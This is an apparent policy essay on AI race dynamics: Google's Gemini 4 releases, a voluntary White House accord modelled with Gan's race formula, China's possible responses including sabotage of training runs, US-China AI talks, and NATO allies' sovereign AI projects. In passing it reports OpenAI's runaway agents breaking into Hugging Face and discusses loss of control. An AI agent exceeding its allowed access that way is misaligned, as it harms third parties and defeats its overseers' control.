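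Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, a Google manager had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Releases reflect months of earlier work, so they don't prove that Google ignored Hassabis's endorsement. But they show the risk Anthropic took when it put off one training run by six weeks, because a domestic rival kept releasing models in the meantime.

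In September, Alberto expected other companies to find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If Google's claim about Neon is right, he was proved wrong about two months later. A company that can lose its position so quickly will find it hard to plan a long period of caution, however large the US lead over China is.

### The government's case against slowing

The US government could use the national lead to impose the same delay on all US AI companies, which no company can do itself. President Trump has refused to do so. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter." If they mean this literally, they think the winner's advantage is as large as it can be, which makes restraint hardest to sustain in Roussel and colleagues' model.

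Commentators have used the lead in the same way. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump days after Amodei's first essay. On this view, any slowdown helps China, so no lead is ever large enough to justify one.

Companies have encouraged this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms invoke the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. They use it to argue for lighter regulation and military partnerships, and some argue for export controls. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Firms that would have to pay for compliance have an interest in this argument, and Anthropic has an interest in limits on its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't show whether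 the fear of China is justified.

### The White House accord

The government's main response so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it on 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They accepted four layers of safeguards and auditing, but they face no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI, as Gan notes.

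Gan uses his model of competing companies to ask what such an accord can achieve. A company in the model compares the safety gained from another month of delay with what the delay costs it. Let *V* be the fall in accumulated danger from one more month. A racing company accepts the month only if

$$V \geq Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how impatient they are for profit. The prize for winning is a share *π* of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a company's odds. The first term contains *N* because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The second term is what a company gains by taking the prize from its rivals.

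With three companies, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of that. Under a common rule for all three, a month of delay would be worth accepting if it reduced the danger by only 0.25 percent, because no company would lose ground to another.

Audits leave that threshold where it was. They may lead companies to spend more on safety, but every company still gains as much as before from being fast. Gan tests this by raising the share of compute that each company spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent. The danger falls, but companies respond by racing harder. His results, with the duration in the second row worked out from his formula, are:

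| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period modelled | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race, 5% of compute on safety | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies race, 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

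(If companies under the unlimited common rule also spent 25 percent on safety, the risk would be about 4 percent.)

The third row is the most relevant to the US lead, because twelve months is the upper end of Amodei's range for the lead over China. A common rule that used all twelve months would cut the risk by a little more than a third, provided that China neither slowed down nor overtook the United States. The delay of more than four years in the last row is far longer than any lead the United States has, and would need China's agreement.

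In Gan's model, companies race each other for a commercial prize, and they would do so even without a foreign competitor. More companies make the race more dangerous. Two companies spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research and face a 53 percent risk, while four or five spend 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk. Because the model does not include China, a wider US lead over China would not change these figures.

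These numbers deserve little trust, because Gan assumed the 75 percent starting risk for illustration and chose the value of *κ* so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. His finding that competition for the prize explains most of the speed therefore depends partly on these choices. With a starting risk of 25 percent, ending that competition closes a smaller share of the gap in risk between a race and a common rule, though still most of it.

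The reasoning about audits is more reliable than the numbers. An auditor can find weak safeguards and shame a company into fixing them, which may prevent another Hugging Face attack. But passing an audit doesn't reduce a company's reason to hurry. Amodei's proposed waiting period would address speed more directly because it would bind Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so none would fall behind the others by obeying it.

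## How China may respond to being behind

A waiting period passed by Congress would bind all American companies but no Chinese ones. Its effect on the danger would depend partly on how China responded. China can settle for second place, follow closely, drop precautions, steal or sabotage American work, threaten force, or negotiate. It can do several of these at once, and which ones it chooses depends on what its government wants from AI.

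### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The Chinese government's published targets are mostly about using AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, it called for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

Some Chinese companies aim to build human-level AI or go beyond it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that human-level AI would only be a starting point on the way to superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is human-level AI.

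Specialists disagree about what China is pursuing in AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), found little evidence that Beijing was racing for superintelligence, and worried that American talk of such a race could start one. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that Western observers focus too narrowly, because China is also pursuing general AI through brain-inspired systems and AI that learns by operating in the physical world. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against export controls from around mid-2025, counts CSET among the early promoters of restricting chips to slow China.

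The same essay claims that China's leading AI companies are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Anthropic's report of DeepSeek models coordinating unmanned vehicles seems to conflict with this claim, although an army can buy a product from a company that has no other military ties.

China's behaviour in the chip market is more informative than its speeches. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would presumably want every good chip it could get. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks China is trying to build its own chips instead and is "probably many years behind". Giving up computing power now for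 independence later looks like a plan for the 2030s. However, Bessent has an interest in describing US policy as successful, and Chinese companies may be getting better chips by renting or smuggling them.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) judged that Chinese leaders did not yet see AI as a matter of the Communist Party's survival. That could change. If it did, Brundage and Werner would expect Beijing to merge the country's AI effort into one national champion, or to build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. Either would be visible from outside China. The data centre would also need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which China doesn't have.

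### Settling for second place, or following closely

A country can do well in second place if it does not expect the first superintelligence to decide the whole competition. JPMorgan analysts, quoted approvingly by the state-run Global Times, wrote that the US still leads in capability while China competes on "cost, openness and distribution". President Xi Jinping has called for a governance framework among developing countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

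This is the least dangerous response for the race itself, because China would have no reason to rush and the US would have less reason to fear that it would. But open-weight models create a different danger, because anyone who downloads one can remove its protections. Brundage and Werner give the example of someone adapting a language model to biochemistry and using it to design a new pathogen. An American pause would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

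A close follower can also overtake the leader. Arbel and Tokson recall that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that the much smaller OpenAI used it to take the lead. They also think OpenAI's first reasoning model moved part of the contest from computing power to algorithms, where Chinese developers can invent as well as copy. A fast follower may therefore not stay harmless, because a new idea could put it ahead. The US advantage in computing power makes that less likely, since developers still need computing power to train a model that uses the idea.

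### Cutting corners to catch up

In Stafford and colleagues' race model, a competitor that is behind but capable may gamble with a technology it doesn't understand. Chinese developers take fewer visible precautions than the leading American ones. Few of them publish safety test results, and CAISI found a DeepSeek model much easier to trick than US models.

Being behind may not be why Chinese developers get low safety grades. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. These grades fit the idea that developers who are behind cut corners on safety, whatever their nationality, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that the richest companies can afford more safety staff,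 or that only the most capable models have needed such staff so far.

Chinese law is stricter than American law in requiring a company to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public. The required tests mostly cover content, including political content, and do little to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Officials have begun to consider other risks, and the national safety framework they revised in September 2025 includes preventing loss of control. The Cairo Review essay describes a Chinese network of safety organisations, which debuted in Paris in February 2025 and develops ways to test models.

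The armed forces may be the more worrying case. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on AI recommendations unless someone defines which decisions are reserved for people. Feeling outmatched gives a military more reason to take that risk, but so does wanting to stay ahead.

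### Theft and sabotage

Stealing a model's weights would let China catch up without cutting corners on safety, and distillation already lets it close part of the gap. China could also use sabotage to slow the US down.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any great power would try to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance. (Wang then ran Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers and the US military, and is now Meta's chief AI officer.) They expect a threatened state to escalate from spying on the project to secretly corrupting its training runs, then to attacking its data centres' power and cooling systems with malware, and finally to bombing the data centres. Because each power can do this to the others, each has a reason not to make the bid. The three call this Mutual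 Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy, and believe it already describes the current situation.

A small inequality shows what the argument needs. Let *L* be what China would lose if a US bid succeeded, and *q* the chance of success as Beijing sees it. Sabotage removes a fraction *r* of that chance and has an expected cost *K*, which includes retaliation. China gains from sabotage if

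$$q\,r\,L > K$$

Suppose a US victory would do China 100 units of harm (*L* = 100), the US project has a 50% chance of success (*q* = 0.5), and an attack would cut that chance by a fifth (*r* = 0.2). The attack's benefit to China is then 10. A deniable cyberattack with an expected harm to China of 5 is worthwhile. A missile strike with an expected harm of 60 is not, because even ending the project permanently would bring a benefit of only 50. If the US lead widens until *q* is 0.9, the same strike becomes worthwhile, provided it removes more than two-thirds of the project's chance of success. These numbers are invented, but in general, desperate measures become more worthwhile to China as a US victory looks more certain.

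Critics can dispute each term. Developers keep copies of their models and spread their work over many sites, so sabotage might only delay them, and *r* would be small. Beijing may also not know *q*. A training run that is about to produce superintelligence looks like any other from the outside, so China could act too late or on a false alarm. Arbel and Tokson doubt that *L* is as large as people assume. Many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, and it's far from clear that even very advanced AI could disable them, so China could still deter an attack after losing the AI race.

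It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance, because AI improves a little every month, while a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise some of this problem and want the powers to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. China might then tolerate a US lead of several months, though not a monopoly, but without these measures it could have trouble telling the two apart.

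### Force, and the Manhattan Trap

Taiwan is the closest link between AI and war because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips for American designers. The Cairo Review essay warns that if Beijing believed US companies were close to human-level AI, it might make a move against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. Beijing could act on that belief even if it were wrong. Brundage and Werner list an earlier invasion of Taiwan and attacks on other choke points in chip production among China's possible reactions to a lead it finds threatening.

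So far these are analysts' scenarios. When the foreign ministry and *Global Times* responded to Amodei in September, they complained about containment and did not threaten force.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a US race to superintelligence would endanger the security and democracy it was meant to protect, in part by raising the risk of war with China. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. If both assumptions are true, China must treat an approaching American success as a threat to its existence, and the risk of war rises as the United States gets closer. Haste also raises the risk that the winner loses control of its own system. Even if the United States avoids war and keeps control, a few people will hold power that courts,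 Congress and voters cannot check.

On this view, the US and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint and races only out of fear that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to cheat even when the other cooperates.

The usual reply is that racing may be terrible and still be the best available option. If China would build superintelligence anyway, or if neither side could check the other's promises, American restraint would give China the same decisive advantage. Opponents of racing therefore need to show both that a race is dangerous and that a reliable agreement is possible, which depends on verification methods that nobody has yet tried on AI. A second reply is that a rational China would also take American nuclear weapons into account, and might prefer second place to a war.

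Others, such as Arbel and Tokson, think no AI lead would be decisive. If they are right, war is less likely, but the reason to hurry also disappears. The dilemma therefore applies to those who make the strongest claims about winning, including President Trump and Bessent.

A US lead could make the AI race either less or more dangerous. A country two years ahead doesn't need to rush, so it can lower the risk of losing control of AI. But Beijing would conclude from the same lead that waiting will not help. Whether the first effect outweighs the second depends on what China expects the United States to do if it wins. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to assure Beijing that it will not use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule in China.

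### What export controls do to Chinese behaviour

Supporters of export controls say the controls reduce danger by widening the US lead, while opponents say they increase it by convincing Beijing that the US is hostile and pushing China to build its own chips. The evidence supports part of each view.

Brundage and Werner criticize confrontation with China, but they think chip export controls have, on balance, slowed China's catching up. They expect the controls only to delay China's development of very powerful AI. They add that Chinese engineers, short of chips, learned to get more out of each one, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model.

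The claim that the controls sped up China's self-sufficiency is harder to test because China had already been investing in chip independence for about a decade. The controls can't have started that effort, but they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy worse chips from domestic suppliers. The weak demand for H200s suggests that Beijing now values independence enough to forgo American chips it could legally buy. If so, loosening the controls would no longer restore much of China's dependence on them. Huawei's output, however, is still only a small fraction of Nvidia's.

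Beijing regards the controls as hostile. By May 2025 it had retaliated with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, according to the Cairo Review essay. In September 2026 a *Global Times* editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because he had asked for stricter limits on chips. Arbel and Tokson describe how a security dilemma escalates, as each side takes the other's defensive measures for preparations to attack and responds with its own.

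But hostile language does not necessarily lead to dangerous conduct. The Cairo Review essay predicted that US policy would keep blocking progress on AI safety with China. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits again, this time on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later and discussed keeping AI under human control, although the limits may have reduced what the talks could achieve.

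Controls may matter more through a slower effect, which is to push China to make its own chips. The less China depends on Taiwanese and American chips, the less it would lose from a war that stopped their production. Controls that succeed in the short run could therefore weaken one of the restraints on China's use of force in the long run. Ending the controls would not necessarily restore that restraint, because China might become self-sufficient for its own reasons.

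People who argue about export controls often have money at stake. The controls cost chipmakers sales in China, and Anthropic gains from weaker competitors. The Cairo Review essay also notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's CEO, warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create a "perfect storm" for safety disasters.

### Bargaining

China first responded to Amodei's September proposal to pace AI by refusing to discuss it on his terms. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called such warnings fearmongering that would disrupt global governance. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back other countries' innovation. Amodei feared AI that nobody controls, but Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security.

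Experts quoted in *Global Times* saw the proposal as a tactic by those who are ahead. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. State media have an obvious interest in this interpretation, but Amodei supported it by asking for both a slowdown and tighter limits on China in the same essay.

Even so, the two governments were already moving towards talks. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested at the time that leaving chip exports to other meetings would improve the atmosphere. Washington did so in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September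 and kept export controls out of the discussion.

By the end of that week, Xi's state visit had produced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo, who had just dismissed Amodei, called the dialogue an "important pathway". He wants the United Nations to have a central role, while Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

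An incident channel would let one country call the other and explain if its runaway AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Without an explanation, the victim might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an incident and who would answer at each end.

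*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators told its writer that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November. The writer thinks they should first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control. The commentary also calls for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and the consequences of failing to report them. These terms are more demanding than those in the September announcement.

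The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's summary says that AI should stay under human control but names no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the overall operation, or how anyone would check. In 2024 Xi and President Biden made a similar but narrower promise about nuclear weapons.

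Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and that the two countries were preparing for it through their trade talks. Before the summit, Bessent had hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), likewise proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be the first topic to affect how fast AI is developed, if only slightly.

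### Does a lead give leverage, or does only parity work?

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic expect China to accept limits when it is clearly losing. The opposing view is that no country agrees to limits that would keep it behind, so China would accept them only near parity. Roussel and colleagues' model gives some support to the second view, since in the model a state slightly behind refuses a mutual pause that a tied state might accept.

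The Cold War suggests that a country that is behind may accept some agreements and refuse others. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. In 1963, when the US had several times as many warheads, the two countries set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests except underground, which left the US lead in place. They did not limit the weapons themselves until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and both sides capped their numbers of long-range missiles.

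The talks of 2026 fit this pattern so far. An incident channel and a statement about human control require neither side to give up any capability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thinks the American lead helped on Washington's side, because Trump's confidence that the US is ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions. Chan considers a grand bargain very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Any leverage the lead gives the US over Beijing is not yet visible, and Washington has kept chips, its strongest source of leverage, out of the talks.

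What an agreement limits may matter as much as who is ahead. If the US is seven months ahead and both countries agree to develop AI at half their normal speed, the capability gap stays the same, but China now needs 14 months to reach America's present level. China would be agreeing to stay behind. Under a common ceiling, neither country could go beyond a certain level of capability until both could show that it was safe. China could keep advancing until it reached the ceiling and drew level with the US. This gives China far more reason to accept a ceiling than a speed limit, but the US would have to give up its lead.

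## What NATO allies are building and why

A ceiling or speed limit agreed between Washington and Beijing would not bind France, Germany or Canada. All three are middle powers, states with real resources that cannot match the US or China alone, and all three are paying for AI that they hope to control themselves. The usual name for this is sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can build, run or control without another state's permission. The name covers three aims with very different costs:

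- a frontier model, built by one ally or by several together
- secure access to somebody else's frontier models, through contracts, treaties or bargaining power
- national control over the AI that armed forces and public services use

An army that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has achieved the third aim without coming near the first.

### Fear of dependence

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave the best-known statement of the political motive at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He described "a rupture, not a transition" in the international order and said great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that middle powers should act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." On AI, he said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons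 and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies, most of them American. Three days earlier, President Trump had threatened eight European NATO members with tariffs for opposing his bid for Greenland, a threat he dropped the day after Carney spoke.

Allies had already seen in Ukraine what an American withdrawal could look like. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed Kyiv to negotiate. The war also made drones and their targeting software urgent purchases for European armies.

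Governments also want the jobs and profits from AI. Berliner Zeitung's *Digitalgipfel in Berlin* quotes the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, on the growth and employment he expects from it. It also reports a finding by the Ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich, that no EU country depends more on foreign information technology than Germany. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* describes a column by Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral. He predicts that if Europe is passive, it will get second-tier export versions of AI and pay trillions of euros to license them. Mensch isn't neutral, because Mistral sells the alternative, but he also warns that a foreign supplier can cut off access without notice, and one had done so three months earlier.

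### Access to US models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it and published the results. European Union countries had less access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model.

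Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reports that Anthropic refused EU regulators access to Mythos, while OpenAI said it would give the EU access to its latest model.

On 12 June the US government took the decision out of the companies' hands. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export-control order to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models kept working. Two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5, but only to some American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). Washington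 also blocked or delayed foreigners' access to OpenAI's latest model, as The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports. (Austria's digital minister responded by proposing that Anthropic move its headquarters to the EU, which nobody expects.)

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after the company's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

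Allies were not treated alike. Britain could test Mythos in April because it had an institute that AI companies already worked with, which suggests that a middle power can earn early access by having something useful to offer. But permission to test a model does not guarantee continued access. A European hospital or ministry that had built its systems on Fable 5 would have lost them on 12 June, regardless of what ENISA or the British institute was allowed to do.

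The order does not seem to have been aimed at allies. In *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay from the week of the shutdown, Anton Leicht attributes it to domestic worries about cybersecurity and calls the rest of the world "collateral damage". Leicht works on middle powers and AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. If he is right, better relations with Washington would not have protected anyone, because nobody there was thinking about allies when they signed the order.

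Within a month, the European Commission admitted in its cybersecurity action plan of 7 July that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that access to them is often decided through opaque processes (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

### What each ally is building

France's Mistral is the only European company seriously trying to build general-purpose models near the frontier. According to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company has raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, a record for a European technology company, and intends to spend the money on frontier research and compute. 이 reports in *라마 설계자들 파리에 모였다…AI 인프라 구축 나선 유럽* that Mistral plans up to one gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe by 2030. Mistral started with frontier experience, since its founders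 were two of the first researchers behind Meta's Llama models and a former Google DeepMind researcher. Three more of those Llama researchers joined later.

Mistral's independence has limits. Samsung led its latest investment round, and Nvidia and several American funds hold shares. Brookings notes that the company increasingly relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft's money and customers.

Germany has set the most explicit target for frontier models. At a government summit in Berlin on 2 November 2026, it presented plans to become a sovereign AI nation and help build at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Directorul general Mistral*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz also wants to quadruple the country's computing capacity by 2030, as Presse Augsburg's *Digitalgipfel* reports. But the government's largest recent AI deal, a letter of intent with Nvidia,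 is mainly about models for industry. Wildberger defines sovereignty as having a choice of suppliers, which is closer to secure access than to a German frontier model. *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), a critique by the digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, notes that the plan's deadline falls a year after the current parliament ends.

The United Kingdom has mostly sought access to US companies' models. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and its AI Security Institute has become one of the main outside testers of their models. It also has a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies, about a thousandth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs.

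Canada has concentrated on computing power under national control, announcing a C$2 billion programme in December 2024 and adding C$926 million over five years in its 2025 budget. It also supports Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses and governments. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to work together on AI and reduce their dependence on others. This puts Carney's Davos argument into practice, though so far on a small scale.

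The Dutch state's projects are modest too. It has put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model that public bodies can use, and is helping fund a €200 million AI computing centre in Groningen. The Netherlands matters more because of ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. ASML also led Mistral's previous investment round. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and President Emmanuel Macron of France planned to host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December to strengthen Europe's technological independence.

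Twenty-three of NATO's 32 members belong to the EU, which has the largest programme. It has 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres open to researchers and start-ups, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026), and wants to add seven much larger "gigafactories". In February 2025 the European Commission set out a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. In July 2026 it opened a tender offering up to €10 billion of EU and national money, about half of it from the EU, and it hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

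Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, blames the slow progress on a fight between member states over spending in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. At the summit on 13 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion. The leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

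They have yet to agree on what the money is for. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) describes a preparatory note that lists Europe's foreign dependencies at every level, from chips and cloud services to advanced models. Yet in September, leading EU politicians had argued that Europe should build applications on foreign models instead of competing at the frontier. Mensch calls this a "total trap" because whoever controls the model controls what the application can do.

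Mistral also refused to join Dario Amodei and Sam Altman's calls to slow AI down. According to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), it saw the calls as an American tactic to protect a lead. If Mistral succeeds, it would therefore be one more company to persuade before any slowdown.

### Military AI

NATO itself buys software from US companies. In April 2025 it announced that it had acquired the Maven Smart System from Palantir, a data-analysis company, for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. The software combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan operations and choose targets. NATO said the purchase took six months, one of the fastest in its history. That November its communications agency signed a contract with Google to provide an analysis and training centre in Poland with a cloud service cut off from the public internet. The closed system protects the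 data from outsiders, but NATO would still need Google and Palantir to maintain and update the software.

In January 2026, France's defence ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces and associated research bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. This is the clearest case of a government paying for national control without waiting for a frontier model.

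The best-known European defence company working on AI is Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021. It makes AI for fighter aircraft and attack drones, has supplied drones to Ukraine, and has worked with Mistral since 2025 on models for military use. Britain buys from both American and European companies. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir that could be worth up to £750 million in defence work over five years. In November 2026 its defence minister, Wes Streeting, announced that Britain and Germany would test, develop and introduce military AI together. This is still a plan, and officials and companies from the two countries are due to meet in spring 2027.

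Most of these systems do not need the best model in the world. A drone has to recognise a vehicle when its radio link is jammed, so a small model trained for that task and running on the drone is more useful than a huge one in a data centre. But in cyber defence, if an attacker has a model that finds flaws nobody else can find, the defender wants one at least as good, which is why the fight over access in 2026 was about Mythos.

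### How far the allies are from the frontier

Mistral released its latest large model, ML4, in October 2026. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) presents it as Europe's entry in a contest between American and Chinese open-weight models. Even if ML4 were the best open-weight model, it would be about four months behind the best closed models, based on Epoch AI's figure for the average gap between the two.

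Mistral also seems not to have had the best models. Ecosia, a German search engine, replaced them with Chinese ones, which its chief executive said halved costs and improved overall performance, according to CursDeGuvernare. One customer's decision is weak evidence, and a newer Mistral model might have changed it. But Ecosia is the kind of European company that sovereign AI is supposed to serve, and it had no reason to prefer a Chinese supplier except price and quality.

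Europe plans to spend far less on compute than US technology companies. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU's gigafactories would cost about €30 billion, or $35 billion at the exchange rate Brookings uses. That is about a twentieth of the five companies' expected spending in 2026, and Europe would spread it over several years.

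Mistral plans one gigawatt of capacity, while Leicht estimates that one major US laboratory has scheduled five to six over the next four years. On the Institute for Progress's figures, each halving of compute puts a developer a little over three months behind, so a developer with one gigawatt would trail one with five or six by about eight months. Copying could narrow that gap. Mistral's renting of some capacity to customers would widen it, as would the capacity Leicht expects American laboratories to add beyond what they have scheduled. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Mistral's present plans would make it a follower, about as far behind as China is now.

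Money explains more of this gap than talent does. Europe has roughly as many AI specialists as the United States, about 325,000, and as many new AI start-ups each year, according to figures from the investment company Prosus and the data firm Dealroom. Europe lacks funding at a later stage, when its AI companies raise large sums to expand, and 73 percent of the investors leading those rounds are American.

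### Leicht's price for a serious attempt

Leicht argues that if Washington really might lock allies out, and if frontier AI really is decisive, then only a model at the frontier will do. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and breaks it down roughly as follows:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
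| Measures to keep voters on side, such as cheaper electricity and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented and repurposed computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity supply and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

He calls these figures informed guesses and says he is no expert on chips. At least one is too high. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, they would cost at most $5 billion over four years. The difference barely affects the total. Von der Leyen's €500 billion looks similar but has to pay for much more, including chip factories.

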